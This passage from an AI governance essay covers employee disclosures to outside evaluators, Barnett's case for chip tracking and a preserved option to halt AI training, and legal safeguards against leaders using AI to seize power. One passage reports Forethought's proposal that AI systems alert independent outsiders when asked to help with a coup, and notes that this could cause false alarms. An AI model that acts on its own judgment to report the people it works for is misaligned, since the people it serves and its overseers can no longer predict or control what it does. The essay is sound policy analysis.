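The limits on what an AI company's employees may tell outside evaluators can be unclear, as a recent dispute at OpenAI shows. The company dismissed three employees in autumn 2026 for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. A law that said what employees may tell an evaluator would protect both employees and companies.

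None of this helps if people are no longer involved in the work. Forethought therefore suggests that AI systems alert independent outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup. This could produce many false alarms, and whoever retrains the model could remove the behavior.

### The danger of refusing power

The six questions so far mainly concern the danger of a new state power. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes the opposite danger, that governments may one day decide they must restrain advanced AI and find they no longer can.

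Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could destroy humanity. He points out that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Governments can prevent dangerous training by monitoring a fairly small number of large data centres. Once a dangerous model exists, they would have to monitor much smaller groups of chips.

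Ordering the developer to delete the model would not solve the problem. Training leaves many copies on different machines, and the weights of a leading open model, at about a terabyte, fit on an ordinary hard drive. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that no copy survives.

Better training methods could also make restrictions based on computing power ineffective. Estimates of how quickly they reduce the computing power needed for a given ability range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. If training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today, training an equally capable one in three years might take about 3,700 chips at the slower rate (100,000/3³) and less than one at the faster rate (100,000/60³). This range is too wide to predict when it will be too late to act.

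Governments might also obstruct one another. Barnett expects that some could stockpile chips before an international ban or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres.

His warning is a serious objection to refusing the state new powers until it has proved trustworthy. A legislature can usually grant next year a power it refuses this year, but if chips have spread around the world without records by then, the government will not easily find them. A successful power grab may be just as hard to reverse, so neither granting nor refusing power is automatically safe.

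For now, Barnett asks for much less than a government would need to stop AI development. He wants states to track AI chips, keep chip-making concentrated in a few places, and fund research on monitoring. Developers would have to report their models' capabilities and any incidents, and governments might place permanent inspectors with them, as the US does at nuclear plants. He also wants the United States and China to start sharing information. Most of these measures do well on the six questions because they give officials knowledge about companies and hardly any power over citizens.

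Two of Barnett's proposals need more care. He would require new chips to stop working unless their location could be verified, which raises the same worries as other remote limits on chips. He also suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of chips and encouraging them to rent computing power from large data centres. Newspapers and universities would then depend on a few companies that a president could pressure. Limiting only large orders would avoid most of this harm but leave more chips scattered among small owners.

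An actual halt would require far greater powers, including restrictions on research and perhaps regular interviews with scientists. A legislature can prepare for a halt without granting those powers yet, by paying for the monitoring now and requiring a separate vote before anyone uses it to stop training. This would preserve the option of a halt, as Barnett wants, while leaving the decision outside the executive.

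### Leaders who remove the safeguards

A determined leader could dismiss the board, repeal the audit requirements and switch off the logs. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes but still expects them to reduce the risk substantially.

A leader cannot single-handedly remove some of the conditions placed on a government's control of frontier AI. Forethought gives the example of a contract with an AI company, whose terms the government cannot rewrite by itself. But the government can turn to another supplier, as the Pentagon did after its dispute with Anthropic, so contracts will restrain it only if every capable supplier insists on similar limits or the law requires them to.

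Forethought also argues that many leaders are opportunists, who would seize power if it became easy but would not spend years planning to remove every obstacle. The high success rate of self-coups fits this view, although President Yoon's attempt in South Korea shows that some leaders act despite poor odds. Safeguards that impose little burden are also harder to remove, because a leader cannot easily claim that they slow down important work.

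Finally, nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power when AI becomes capable enough to help. Today's leaders therefore have a reason to accept limits that will also bind their rivals. A leader who expects to stay in office long has less reason to accept them, so legislators should adopt these limits before anyone has a decisive advantage.

Removing a safeguard can warn other people if they notice and treat it as a warning. But in executive aggrandizement, where a leader weakens checks on his power one step at a time, each step may look harmless. Legislators could discourage one such step, dismissing the board of a national AI project, by providing that the project loses its funding and its authority to train models whenever the board has too few members to vote. A president who dismissed the board would then halt his own project. He could order the engineers to continue, but he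 would have to break the law openly while he still needed their help.
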